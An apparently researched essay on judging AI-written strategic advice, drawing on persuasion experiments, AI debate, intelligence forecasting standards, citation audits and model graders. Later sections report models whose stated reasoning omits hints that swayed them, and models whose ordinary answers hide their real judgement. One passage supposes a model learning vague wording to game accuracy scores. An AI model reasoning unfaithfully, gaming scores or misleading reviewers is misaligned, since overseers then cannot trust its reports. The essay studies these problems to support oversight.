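In an investment experiment, a chatbot swayed people whether its advice was right or wrong. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was no less influential when it was presented as a bank's and the bank's interest was disclosed.

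People may do better if they can learn which adviser to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this by having each participant discuss five puzzles about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant. For the first four, some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, participants followed the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, and the researchers concluded that a good record made no difference in that case.

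Feedback was only a partial defence. In one experiment, the assistant persuaded 61% of participants on the fifth puzzle, even though they had just seen it proved wrong four times in a row. The researchers had picked puzzles that participants were unsure about, so about 40% would have switched by chance. Assistants in that experiment were no more persuasive when they argued for the truth. Across the four experiments, arguing for the truth made assistants more persuasive only with participants who were already very confident in their answer.

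Correct advice seems most likely to win out over persuasive but wrong advice when readers already know the subject well or will soon find out what happened. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. In Egorov and Sonin's model, better-informed users receive more informative and less slanted advice. Officials who read strategic memos often know their subject well, but they are rarely told which of last year's recommendations were wrong.

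### What is known about advice to officials

Officials could be harder or easier to persuade than the participants in these experiments. The participants were mostly paid volunteers or students with little at stake, and they used a system that had been instructed to persuade them. An official has colleagues who can object and may have to defend the decision in public. But an official may use the same system every day without knowing what its training rewarded.

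There is very little direct evidence on whether officials can tell good AI advice from bad. It is also unclear how much ministers use chatbots. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* reports that one digital minister never uses them in that role, according to his department, while a study by Lithuania's public broadcaster indicates that ministers do use them to structure their ideas. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026) describes a trial, registered in June, that gives government officials in Sri Lanka access to an AI platform for research evidence. The trial tests whether they use more evidence as a result, not whether they notice when the platform is wrong.

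*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tests the advice instead of the people who receive it. The researchers gave models real bills from the Romanian Senate and compared the models' analyses with the official memorandum explaining each bill. The study treats the memorandum as the ground truth, but it is the official case for passing the bill, so a model could score well by repeating that case, including any mistakes in it.

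The closest substitute for direct evidence may be research on whether explanations help people use AI predictions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 members of the public to predict whether a student would pass or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and some also saw a written explanation at one of three levels of persuasiveness. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate. This suggests that officials may not catch errors just by reading a memo's reasoning. A later section discusses the more demanding task of auditing a memo's sources and assumptions.

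### Can a second model expose the first?

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. If one model makes a wrong answer convincing, the other might show the judge what is wrong with it. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. An official who asks a chatbot for advice is in a similar position to the judge in consultancy.

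Suppose a debate cuts the judges' approval of convincing wrong answers from 80% to 30%, because the opponent points out their flaws, but also cuts approval of correct answers to 75%, because the opponent attacks those too. In the middle row of the table, the judges would then approve 37.5 correct answers and 14 wrong ones, so 73% of the approved answers would be correct instead of 52%. The effect on later training could be larger, because correct answers would win approval much more often than convincing wrong ones, so training would favor them.

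Three sets of experiments, by Michael, Khan, Kenton and their colleagues, support the basic idea. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that both human and AI judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, in which a single consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, judges often went wrong because the consultant hid relevant evidence that an opponent would have had good reason to bring up. However, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which reports one of these sets of experiments, makes the counter-case that better advocacy can help the judge when both sides have an advocate.

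The effect of debate on accuracy depends heavily on the judge's ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments in which 507 people judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. People's judgements improved, especially among those who had been less confident. In more than 40 experiments with weaker AI models as judges, the effects ranged from significant gains in accuracy to losses. These mixed results are a problem for the cheapest version of the method, which developers would like to use because human judges are too slow and expensive to label training data in bulk.

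Debate also becomes a weaker check as the skill gap between the judge and the debaters widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study that compared four contests between an overseer and a stronger system. Debate gave the overseer the highest success rate for a given difference in skill, but in all four contests the rate fell as the stronger system improved. In theory, a well-designed protocol can get around this. Formal analyses prove that such a protocol can catch a dishonest debater while needing only a few judgements from a person, but the guarantee depends on the person making those judgements reliably.

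Experiments can measure whether debate helps only on questions with known answers, and most strategic questions don't have one. The standard debate also has two answers, one of them right, whereas a memo may compare several poor options. Two debaters built on similar models can miss the same important objection. Each side can also make dozens of claims, and the persuasion experiments suggest that most people can't pick out the false ones.

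A debate about the export memo could still expose factual mistakes, such as a production figure from the wrong year or a misstated licence condition. An official can look those up without trusting either debater. But the two sides could agree on every figure and still dispute what the rival country would have done without the restriction.

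## What do attempts to evaluate intelligence analysis teach?

Long before AI systems gave strategic advice, intelligence agencies had to judge advice they couldn't check. Their analysts tell ministers what a foreign government is likely to do and why, often from incomplete or deliberately misleading evidence, and nobody may ever learn whether the explanation was right. Agencies have evaluated this work in two ways. They set standards for how analysts reach and present conclusions, which is a process check. Much more rarely, they score the conclusions against what happened, which is an output check.

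### Standards for the process

Western agencies adopted written standards after two failures, according to Duffield (2024), in *Analytic Standards in the Context of Military Intelligence*: the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007 and revised it in 2015. ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, as the directive is titled, requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely, informed by all available sources and consistent with nine "tradecraft" standards. Under these, analysts must:

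- describe the quality of their sources
- express uncertainty properly
- separate evidence from assumptions and judgements
- consider alternatives
- address what matters to the reader
- argue clearly and logically
- explain any change from earlier assessments
- make accurate judgements
- use visual material where it helps

A reviewer can check most of these standards on the day a report arrives. The directive's accuracy standard asks only for the most accurate judgement possible on the information available, so a report can meet it and still be wrong. Each agency must regularly evaluate a sample of its reports against the standards. According to *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a report by Artner, Girven and Bruce from the research organisation RAND, these evaluations do not attempt to assess accuracy.

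Agencies also teach structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to expose an analyst's biases. In one of the most prominent, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), the analyst lists every plausible explanation, compares each piece of evidence with all of them, and keeps the explanation that the evidence contradicts least. ACH is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

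Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) can favour the wrong explanation even if the analyst follows every step. In an invented example, 95 of 100 troop build-ups near a border turn out to be exercises and 5 turn out to be invasions. Field hospitals appear before 80% of the invasions but in only 20% of the exercises. If hospitals appear during a new build-up, they count against the exercise explanation, so ACH favours an invasion. But hospitals appear in 4 of the invasions and 19 of the exercises, so the chance of an invasion is only 4 in 23, or about 17%. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, explain that ACH can depart from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, when some hypotheses are initially much more likely than others. They find its popularity surprising, given how little research has tested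 it.

### How accurate are intelligence forecasts?

One Canadian intelligence division made scoring possible by having its analysts attach numbers to their forecasts. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) covers reports that its 15 analysts for the Middle East and Africa wrote between 2005 and 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts gave each forecast a probability from 0 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months. Experts from outside the division then determined what had happened.

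Of 1,514 forecasts, 94% were on the right side of 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.24 for always forecasting the overall rate at which the events happened. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes tried a simple correction that moved forecasts away from 50%, such as from 75% to 90% and from 25% to 10%. It reduced the typical gap between the forecast probabilities and the actual frequency of events from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The test favoured the correction, because they had fitted it to the same forecasts. Underconfidence was worse on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policy. Mandel and Barnes suspect the cause is a professional habit of caution, since analysts have to defend their reports to sceptical managers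 and officials.

These are good results, but no other forecasters answered the same questions, so a well-informed journalist might have done as well. The Canadian analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Those experts forecast different events, though, which may account for some of the difference.

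Few agencies could repeat the study. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most don't track their accuracy, and so don't know how accurate they are or which biases they have. Mandel and Barnes give several reasons for this: analysts seldom use numbers, agencies don't routinely record how events turned out, and some people may fear what a scorecard would reveal.

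### The judgements nobody scored

The 1,514 forecasts were only 39% of the judgements in the Canadian reports:

| Stage of selection | Judgements left |
|---|---|
| All judgements in the reports | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts by a single analyst with complete records | 1,514 |

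Mandel and Barnes checked whether the forecasts they left out could have hidden poor results. The Brier score rose to 0.097 when they counted every forecast without a number as 50%, and to 0.090 when they gave unclear outcomes intermediate values. Both scores are still good, so leaving out unconditional forecasts probably made little difference.

That reassurance doesn't cover the other 40% of judgements, which were explanations of events and conditional forecasts, the kinds closest to strategic advice. In the export memo, a claim about why the rival country is building its own equipment industry would be an explanation, and a claim about what it will do if the ministry restricts exports would be a conditional forecast. Suppose that 94% of the scored judgements were right but only 60% of the unscored ones were. Then 73% of all judgements would be right, while the scorecard would still show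 94%.

The same problem appeared when Mandel and Barnes (2017) extended the work to 3,622 forecasts in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*. They could translate the wording of 2,013 forecasts, such as "likely", into probabilities, but not that of the other 1,609 (44%). The forecasts they could translate were again accurate and underconfident, and the skill did not seem to come mainly from easy topics. Even if all the others counted as 50%, the whole set would still be far better than guesswork. But if researchers couldn't tell what probability an analyst meant, the officials who read the reports probably couldn't either.

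Scoring could also make this problem worse, because analysts whose careers depended on their scores would have a reason to word risky judgements too vaguely to score. Directive 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong, but scores can't reveal whether they do. An AI system trained to get good scores could learn to do the same unless its training also penalised vague answers.

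### What vague words lose

In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%. Their written report to President Kennedy gave the plan "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote that phrase meant "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the episode to introduce a test of how much vague language reduces accuracy.

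Directive 203 ties words to probability ranges to prevent such misunderstandings, so "likely" means 55–80%. Other organisations use different ranges. In the Netherlands armed forces, "likely" means 60–90%, according to *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts* (Manger and van der Weide, 2025). An event with an 85% chance is therefore "very likely" in an American report and "likely" in a Dutch one.

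Many analysts object to using numbers instead of words because they think world politics is too complex for fine distinctions. A leading intelligence textbook asks how a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance, apart from conveying greater conviction. Vague categories might also improve accuracy if they kept overconfident analysts from giving extreme probabilities. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 numerical forecasts that 1,832 people made in tournaments between 2011 and 2015. They grouped the percentages into the categories that common expressions imply. The directive's words give seven categories, "low", "moderate" and "high confidence" give three, and verbs such as "we judge" give only two.

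Coarser forecasts were consistently less accurate. This result did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular scoring rule, and it held for a broad range of forecasters. Most of these forecasters did not work for governments, and the questions were worded precisely enough to be settled, so the study is weaker evidence about the broader claims in a strategic report.

If an event has an 80% chance and the reader takes "likely" to mean 67.5%, the middle of the American range, the reader's expected Brier score is worse by (0.8 − 0.675)², or about 0.016. That is nearly as large as the gap between the best AI systems and the superforecasters in January 2026. Averaged over the whole range from 55% to 80%, the loss is about 0.005. If a reader took a 30% "fair chance" to mean 60%, the expected score would be worse by 0.09. Mandel and Irwin found a substantial loss of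 accuracy when readers of the Canadian forecasts relied on their own interpretation of the words. Officials had to rely on their own interpretation even for the unit that used numbers, because the finished reports left the numbers out.

Statements of confidence add to the confusion. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, because confidence describes how good the evidence is and probability describes the event. The directive forbids analysts to combine the two in one sentence. But Friedman and colleagues point out that the key judgements in the 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the presidential election used confidence levels and none of the report's own probability words. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Russia's president wanted to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. Readers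 had to guess what probability each confidence level implied.

### Do rigorous reports turn out right more often?

Reviewers first have to agree on whether a report meets the standards. Manger and van der Weide cite a test by Marcoci and colleagues, in which 15 people experienced in marking essays scored 64 reports on ODNI's own rating scale. Agreement between individual reviewers was poor, and a reasonably reliable score required averaging the scores of at least three. Some reviewers complained that reports earned points for having a feature, such as a heading that separated evidence from assumptions, however poor the content. One noticed that a report could score highly without answering the question.

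Manger and van der Weide then tested whether more rigorous reports were more accurate. They collected 248 reports by trainee analysts in the Netherlands armed forces but could use only 105, mostly because many of the others described a situation without making a forecast. They scored each report from 0 to 21 on seven of the nine standards, and the average score was 8.2.

More rigorous reports had better Brier scores, but the correlation was only 0.36 in magnitude. Rigour differed more clearly between successful forecasts, which fell on the right side of 50%, and failed ones, which fell on the wrong side. In a random pair of one successful and one failed forecast, the successful one came from the more rigorous report about three times in four. Still, roughly a quarter of successful forecasts came from reports with poor rigour. Forecasts of even odds came from less rigorous reports than successful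 forecasts did, and the events they covered happened only 28% of the time, so many of these forecasts seem to reflect weak analysis rather than real uncertainty.

Four of the seven standards had no significant relationship with the Brier score: describing sources, separating assumptions from evidence, considering alternatives and addressing what matters to the reader. This is uncomfortable because the first three are the most obvious safeguards against another mistake like the one about Iraq. But with 105 reports and mostly low marks, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It also can't show that rigour caused the successes, since a capable analyst may both write a better report and forecast better. The researchers rated the reports after the events, so they may have known what had happened.

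Structured techniques have done no better in tests. Artner and colleagues describe two experiments published in 2000. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. In a 2004 experiment, ACH reduced confirmation bias only among people without a professional intelligence background. Other studies found that appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view they already favoured. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts recently trained in ACH with untrained colleagues from the same cohort. The trained group's probabilities were less consistent with each other and slightly less accurate.

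Structured techniques could make advice easier to check without making it more accurate. A table of hypotheses and evidence lets a reader see which judgement the conclusion depends on and challenge it, though nobody has shown how often readers do this. In RAND's small sample of published reports, those that used structured techniques considered a broader range of outcomes, although the logic behind a technique was not always clear.

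### How the Iraq assumption survived review

The US National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 concluded that Iraq had "begun renewed production" of chemical weapons and that its biological weapons programme was active. Friedman and colleagues quote both statements, which express uncertainty only with the words "we assess" and "we judge". After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active production.

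Several agencies produce such an estimate together, so the error had survived more than one round of review. Iraq had once possessed these weapons and had obstructed United Nations inspectors in the 1990s, and analysts widely assumed that it was still hiding some. To anyone who assumed this, a lack of visible weapons could look like successful concealment. A reviewer who shared the assumption could find the sources cited and the argument coherent, and raise no objection.

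Agreement between agencies is strong evidence only if they can make different mistakes. Suppose five agencies each judge correctly 80% of the time, and the two possible answers are equally likely in advance. If they judge independently, their unanimous answers will be wrong about one time in a thousand. If all five take their answer from one shared assumption that is right 80% of the time, their unanimous answers will be wrong one time in five.

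Duffield reports that the official American inquiry partly blamed a lack of common standards for the poor rigour of the analysis. The British inquiry into the war also blamed poor rigour. Directive 203 now requires analysts to state any assumption an argument depends on and to explain what follows if it is wrong. This would help a sceptical reader, but analysts can do it only if they recognise that they are making an assumption. In 2002, many probably regarded Iraq's weapons as an established fact.

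The estimate's main claims were also about the present, so a scorecard like the Canadian one, which covers only forecasts, would have excluded them. The error became undeniable because the United States occupied the country and searched it, which rarely happens when a claim about a secretive government is mistaken.

### Applying the lessons to AI assessments

Gerald McMahon's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (Belfer Center, 2024) considers how AI tools affect analysts' ability to meet these standards and recommends amending them. The rating studies suggest one reason to do so. An AI system can supply source descriptions, alternative hypotheses and careful statements of uncertainty for any conclusion, and a reviewer who rewards their presence will give the report a good score. The Dutch trainees' rigour may have gone with accuracy because both took skill, and nobody knows whether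 rigour and accuracy also go together in text that a model produces on request. Similarly, Paleka and colleagues found that making AI forecasts more consistent did not make them more accurate.

Using three AI reviewers instead of one could reduce random disagreement, as it did with people, but would do much less about blind spots the models share. A better safeguard is to include reviewers who have different evidence or a reason to doubt the conclusion.

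AI could help most with scoring forecasts. Mandel and Irwin recommend that agencies use numerical probabilities and track their accuracy, and an AI system can attach a probability and a date to every forecast in a report with almost no extra effort. An agency could require this before anyone reads the report, which would leave less room for vague wording. Someone would still have to establish what happened, and the scores would not cover the report's explanations.

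A record of scored forecasts would also show whether the system is underconfident or overconfident, and a simple correction might then reduce the bias. But Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations against copying the Canadian correction without first studying their own forecasts. The same caution applies when an agency replaces one model with another, because the new model may have the opposite bias.

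## How can strategic advice be reviewed when its outcome cannot be checked?

Intelligence agencies check how a report reaches its conclusions, and a company or ministry can do the same with a memo written by an AI system. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force unit still treats how to verify that AI-written intelligence meets the agencies' standards as an open question. But a reviewer can already split a memo into claims, test each with a suitable method, and look for what is missing.

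Suppose, as an invented example, that the board of an AI laboratory must decide whether to release a new model in March or spend three more months testing whether it could help criminals break into computers. An AI system writes a one-page memo recommending release in March. These are its main claims:

| Claim in the memo | Kind | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model completed 4 of 20 simulated attacks, and company policy requires extra safeguards from 10 | Fact | Read the test log and the policy |
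| In a survey, software companies that postponed a product lost 15% of their customers | Fact | Read the survey |
| There is an 80% chance that a rival will release a similar model by June | Forecast | Wait until June, though one outcome is weak evidence |
| If the laboratory releases in March, there is a 2% chance of a serious misuse incident, which would cost $1 billion | Conditional forecast | Wait, and only if the laboratory does release |
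| Three more months of testing would prevent only a tenth of such incidents | Causal claim | Impossible for a single release |
| A delay would cost $40 million if the rival releases first and $10 million if not | Causal claim | Impossible for a single release |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Value judgement | The board has to decide |

Sorting the claims takes perhaps an hour and exposes judgements that look like facts. "The remaining risk is acceptable" sounds like one, but two directors with the same data could disagree about how much harm to outsiders should count. The reviewer should also write down the steps between claims. The memo's step from the low test score to the low risk of misuse assumes that a model that fails most simulated attacks would be little help in real ones. A reviewer who lists only the memo's sentences can miss an assumption like this and pass a wrong memo.

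### Do the sources support the claims?

Suppose the survey exists and contains the 15% figure, but the companies in it sold accounting software and had postponed their products by a year. A reviewer who only opened the link or searched for the number would miss the problem. The reviewer has to read the passage, as with the cases cited in a court filing.

Reports by AI research systems, which search the web and write up what they find, often fail this test. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the sources were on topic. But an AI judge found that the cited sources supported only 39–77% of the claims, depending on the model. These support rates may be too low, because a citation at the end of a passage was treated as the source for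 every uncited sentence before it, and any claim the judge was unsure about counted as unsupported. Newer models may also do better.

When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that the models lose track of which source contained what. Some systems also divide the work among agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes one in which some agents write short research notes and another writes the report from them, which adds a step where errors can occur.

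*OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,649 citations in biomedical answers, all of which pointed to real papers. An AI judge found that 37% of the cited papers fully supported the claim, 47% partly supported it, and 16% were the wrong paper. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 11%. Answers that cited a wrong paper were not detectably less well grounded in other respects, so a reviewer who finds a bad citation should look for a better source before rejecting the claim.

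If a memo has 12 citations and each takes ten minutes to read, checking them all takes two hours. Reading a sample is faster but less reliable. If 3 of the 12 are bad and the reviewer reads 4 at random, the reviewer has about a 25% chance of missing all three.

AI can do much of this review if it compares one claim with one source at a time. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models whether certain research questions had already been studied. Their answers often described a paper as nearly settling a question when it differed from the question in several important ways. When the same models checked each paper separately, they rejected 120 of 138 such overstatements (87%) and wrongly rejected 15 of 245 correct descriptions (6%).

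A wrong memo can pass review because nobody opens its sources. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that listing sources still made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. But the earlier experiment used vetted sources, and readers may have responded to their credibility. If so, listing sources wouldn't protect a board from citations that look credible but fail when checked. Checking sources also can't test the memo's figures of a 2% risk and $1 billion in damage, because the memo gives no source for either.

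### Can another model grade the memo?

A board short of time might ask a second model to grade the whole memo, but the grade may not reflect a flaw in it. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested this kind of grading by planting a known flaw in each of 472 research reports or records of how an AI system did its research. The best of 14 models scored the original above the flawed version for 47.5% of the reports. Ties counted as failures, so this doesn't mean that the model did worse than guessing.

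*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) found that models tend to give similar grades to reports of different quality, most often 80 or 85 out of 100, so ties are common. It attributed 63.5% of judges' errors to judging features unrelated to the agreed criteria. Models can also grade generously. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), a model gave reports an average of 4.48 out of 5, while 11 doctoral students gave them 4.04.

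Models are better at answering specific questions about a report. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three models with three experienced financial analysts on 4,052 judgements about whether a report met a criterion. A model and an analyst agreed 85% of the time, and two analysts agreed 81%. But in *ResearchRubrics* (2025), models fell at least 12 percentage points short of the best agreement between people. Critical analysis matters most in a strategic memo, but in *Autorubric* (2026) two models disagreed on 28% of criteria about it, twice as often as on criteria about listing items or going into depth.

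*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had a judge compare pairs of reports passage by passage and look up the claims that mattered most. The judge chose the same report as human readers, or agreed on a tie, in 69 of 80 cases. This is much better than the result for overall grades, but it measures agreement with readers' preferences, not correctness. Experts may also disagree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), two experts shown the same pair of reports preferred the same one 58% of the time, though the test had only 10 pairs.

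Using several graders may not help either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which covers human rights cases, three model judges agreed with each other more than the human annotators agreed among themselves, but this was not because the models were closer to the annotators' judgement. A second model is therefore most useful for narrow questions, such as whether the survey covers delays of three months.

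### Which assumptions would change the recommendation?

The memo's recommendation depends on a calculation. A 2% chance of $1 billion in damage is an expected loss of $20 million, so testing that prevents a tenth of incidents would save an expected $2 million. The expected cost of delay is 0.8 × $40 million + 0.2 × $10 million = $34 million. The reviewer can reverse each assumption and see whether the recommendation changes.

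| Assumptions | Cost of delay | Damage avoided | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the memo | $34 million | $2 million | Release |
| Delay costs $10 million whatever the rival does | $10 million | $2 million | Release |
| Testing prevents 90% of incidents | $34 million | $18 million | Release |
| Both of these changes | $10 million | $18 million | Delay |
| An incident costs $20 billion | $34 million | $40 million | Delay |

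The memo uses the survey to support its claim that the cost of delay is high, but the recommendation holds even if the survey is useless. The recommendation depends much more on the size of the damage, for which the memo gives no source. A reviewer with little time should therefore first reverse each assumption to see whether the recommendation changes, then spend the remaining hours checking the claims it depends on.

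Reversing one assumption at a time misses cases where the advice changes only if two are reversed together, as when waiting is the better choice only if delay does little harm and testing is useful. Ten assumptions make 45 pairs, which a program can check in seconds if the memo contains a calculation. If it contains only prose, someone has to judge each pair, which takes longer and leaves more room for error.

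Nobody seems to have measured whether reversing assumptions leads to better decisions, but Wu and colleagues include stated assumptions among their criteria for comparing reports. Their example is a report on Japan's elderly consumers, in which total demand could stay stable until 2050 only if higher spending per person made up for a smaller elderly population. A reader who sees that condition can dispute it, but an unwritten assumption goes untested, as the one about Iraq's weapons did in 2002. Here, the board might never ask whether the simulated attacks gave the model the same tools that criminals would have.

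### What does the memo leave out?

The memo omits the option of releasing the model in March to a small group of vetted customers while the laboratory keeps testing. Suppose this would cost $12 million in lost sales and prevent 90% of incidents, which saves $18 million. On the memo's own figures, this option would be better than a full release or a delay, yet every claim in the memo could pass the earlier checks.

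A reviewer can look for omissions by listing the options and evidence they would expect before reading the memo. This takes an expert a few hours. However, the expert may overlook the same things as the system, or not know about evidence that a competitor keeps secret.

AI research systems often leave out one side of a question. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested such systems with leading questions on debated topics and counted an answer as one-sided unless it included at least one statement in favour and one against. By this test, 55% of answers from GPT-5's deep research mode and 95% from Microsoft's Copilot were one-sided. These systems are a year old, but the test was lenient, because a single opposing sentence was enough to pass. The wording of the questions may explain part of the result, so the board should ask what to do about the release rather than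 why a delay would be a mistake.

### Does a case for the other side help?

Someone else can write a second memo arguing for delay, working from the same question without seeing the first memo. If the second memo relies on a security report that the first omitted, the reviewer has found a gap that a sentence-by-sentence check would miss. AI can draft the second memo quickly, but the board still has to read both and verify the claims on which they differ. If the same model writes both, they may share the same important error.

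The closest evidence comes from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). Separate groups of about 25 people judged AI answers to difficult exam questions, and half of the answers were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
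| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

A one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while arguments on both sides helped them reject wrong ones. But each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance. People who saw the model's full reasoning were as accurate overall as people who saw both sides. The result is encouraging, but weaker than the abstract's claim that only two-sided explanations really help.

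Other experiments also indicate that a good rationale is no substitute for checking. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 70% to 75%. The share who overrode wrong advice stayed about the same, at 40% without explanations and 38% with them. Warren and colleagues gave 208 people AI verdicts on factual claims and the documents behind those verdicts. People found the documents most useful but used them less when they also had a written explanation.

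A format that readers like can also make errors harder to find. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people to look for planted errors in AI solutions to short puzzles. People located the error in 57% of the faulty solutions in the most popular format, which set out a plan before carrying it out, and in 95.5% of those with plain step-by-step reasoning. The study was small and a puzzle is much simpler than a memo, but the result is a reason to give reviewers the evidence documents before a polished explanation.

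### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer. A reviewer can rely on this text to show the true basis for a recommendation only if it is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. According to *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the text can be unfaithful by stating reasons that played no part in the answer or by leaving out something that did.

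Researchers can use hints to test whether a model's reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as that a Stanford professor favours a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time.

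Some researchers think this test is too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, from experiments on small models, that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. It also notes that a model can mention a hint that had no influence on its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to reason are much more faithful than others, though that evidence covers only one kind of hint. The reasoning text can therefore provide useful clues, but if it doesn't mention an influence, that is weak evidence that there was none. Palod and colleagues note that the leading developers appear to show users summaries of the reasoning, so reviewers often can't see the full text.

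Suppose the laboratory tells the system in its instructions that the chief executive has promised investors a March release, and the memo omits this. The omission doesn't change whether the calculation is sound, but the promise could have influenced choices that the calculation doesn't explain, such as the $1 billion figure or the missing option of a limited release. The board can test for this by removing the promise from the instructions and running the system again, much as an official can test for sycophancy. However, this reveals only the influences that someone thinks to check for.

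The board can also ask the system directly for its judgement, because a written answer may not convey it. Zyskind tested GPT-6 Astra on 40 questions from newly accepted research papers. When asked for a yes or no, it correctly judged that 98% of them had not been studied, but it made this clear in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models, the more capable ones generally had larger gaps between their direct judgements and their ordinary answers. If the system gives a 55% chance that a March release is the better choice, the board should be suspicious of a memo that sounds certain.

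### What a clean audit allows the board to conclude

If the memo passes every check, the board can rely on the facts the reviewer verified. The directors also know that the recommendation follows from the listed assumptions and which of these would overturn it if false, so they can debate the size of the possible damage instead of the survey. But the audit can't show that the 2% risk is accurate, that more testing would achieve little, or how much harm to outsiders should count.

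How much a passed audit should raise the board's confidence depends on the share of errors the audit catches. The laboratory rarely learns which memos were bad, but it can measure part of this share by planting errors in old memos, as *Time to REFLECT* did. Suppose reviewers catch 17 of 20 false citations but only 4 of 20 deleted options. A clean audit would then be good evidence about a memo's sources but poor evidence that the memo considered every option. The exercise can't test whether reviewers would catch a false assumption that everyone at the laboratory shares, because nobody there would think to plant it.

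## Should AI advice that cannot be checked meet a stricter standard than human advice?

If a consultant had written the memo on the March release, the board would be no better able to tell whether the 2% risk estimate was accurate. Boards and ministries routinely act on human advice they cannot check. They look instead at the adviser's track record, who trained them, what they stand to gain, whether anyone could sue them, and whether another expert agrees.

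### How laypeople choose between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a layperson can have good reason to trust one expert over another when the two disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as degrees and licences, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

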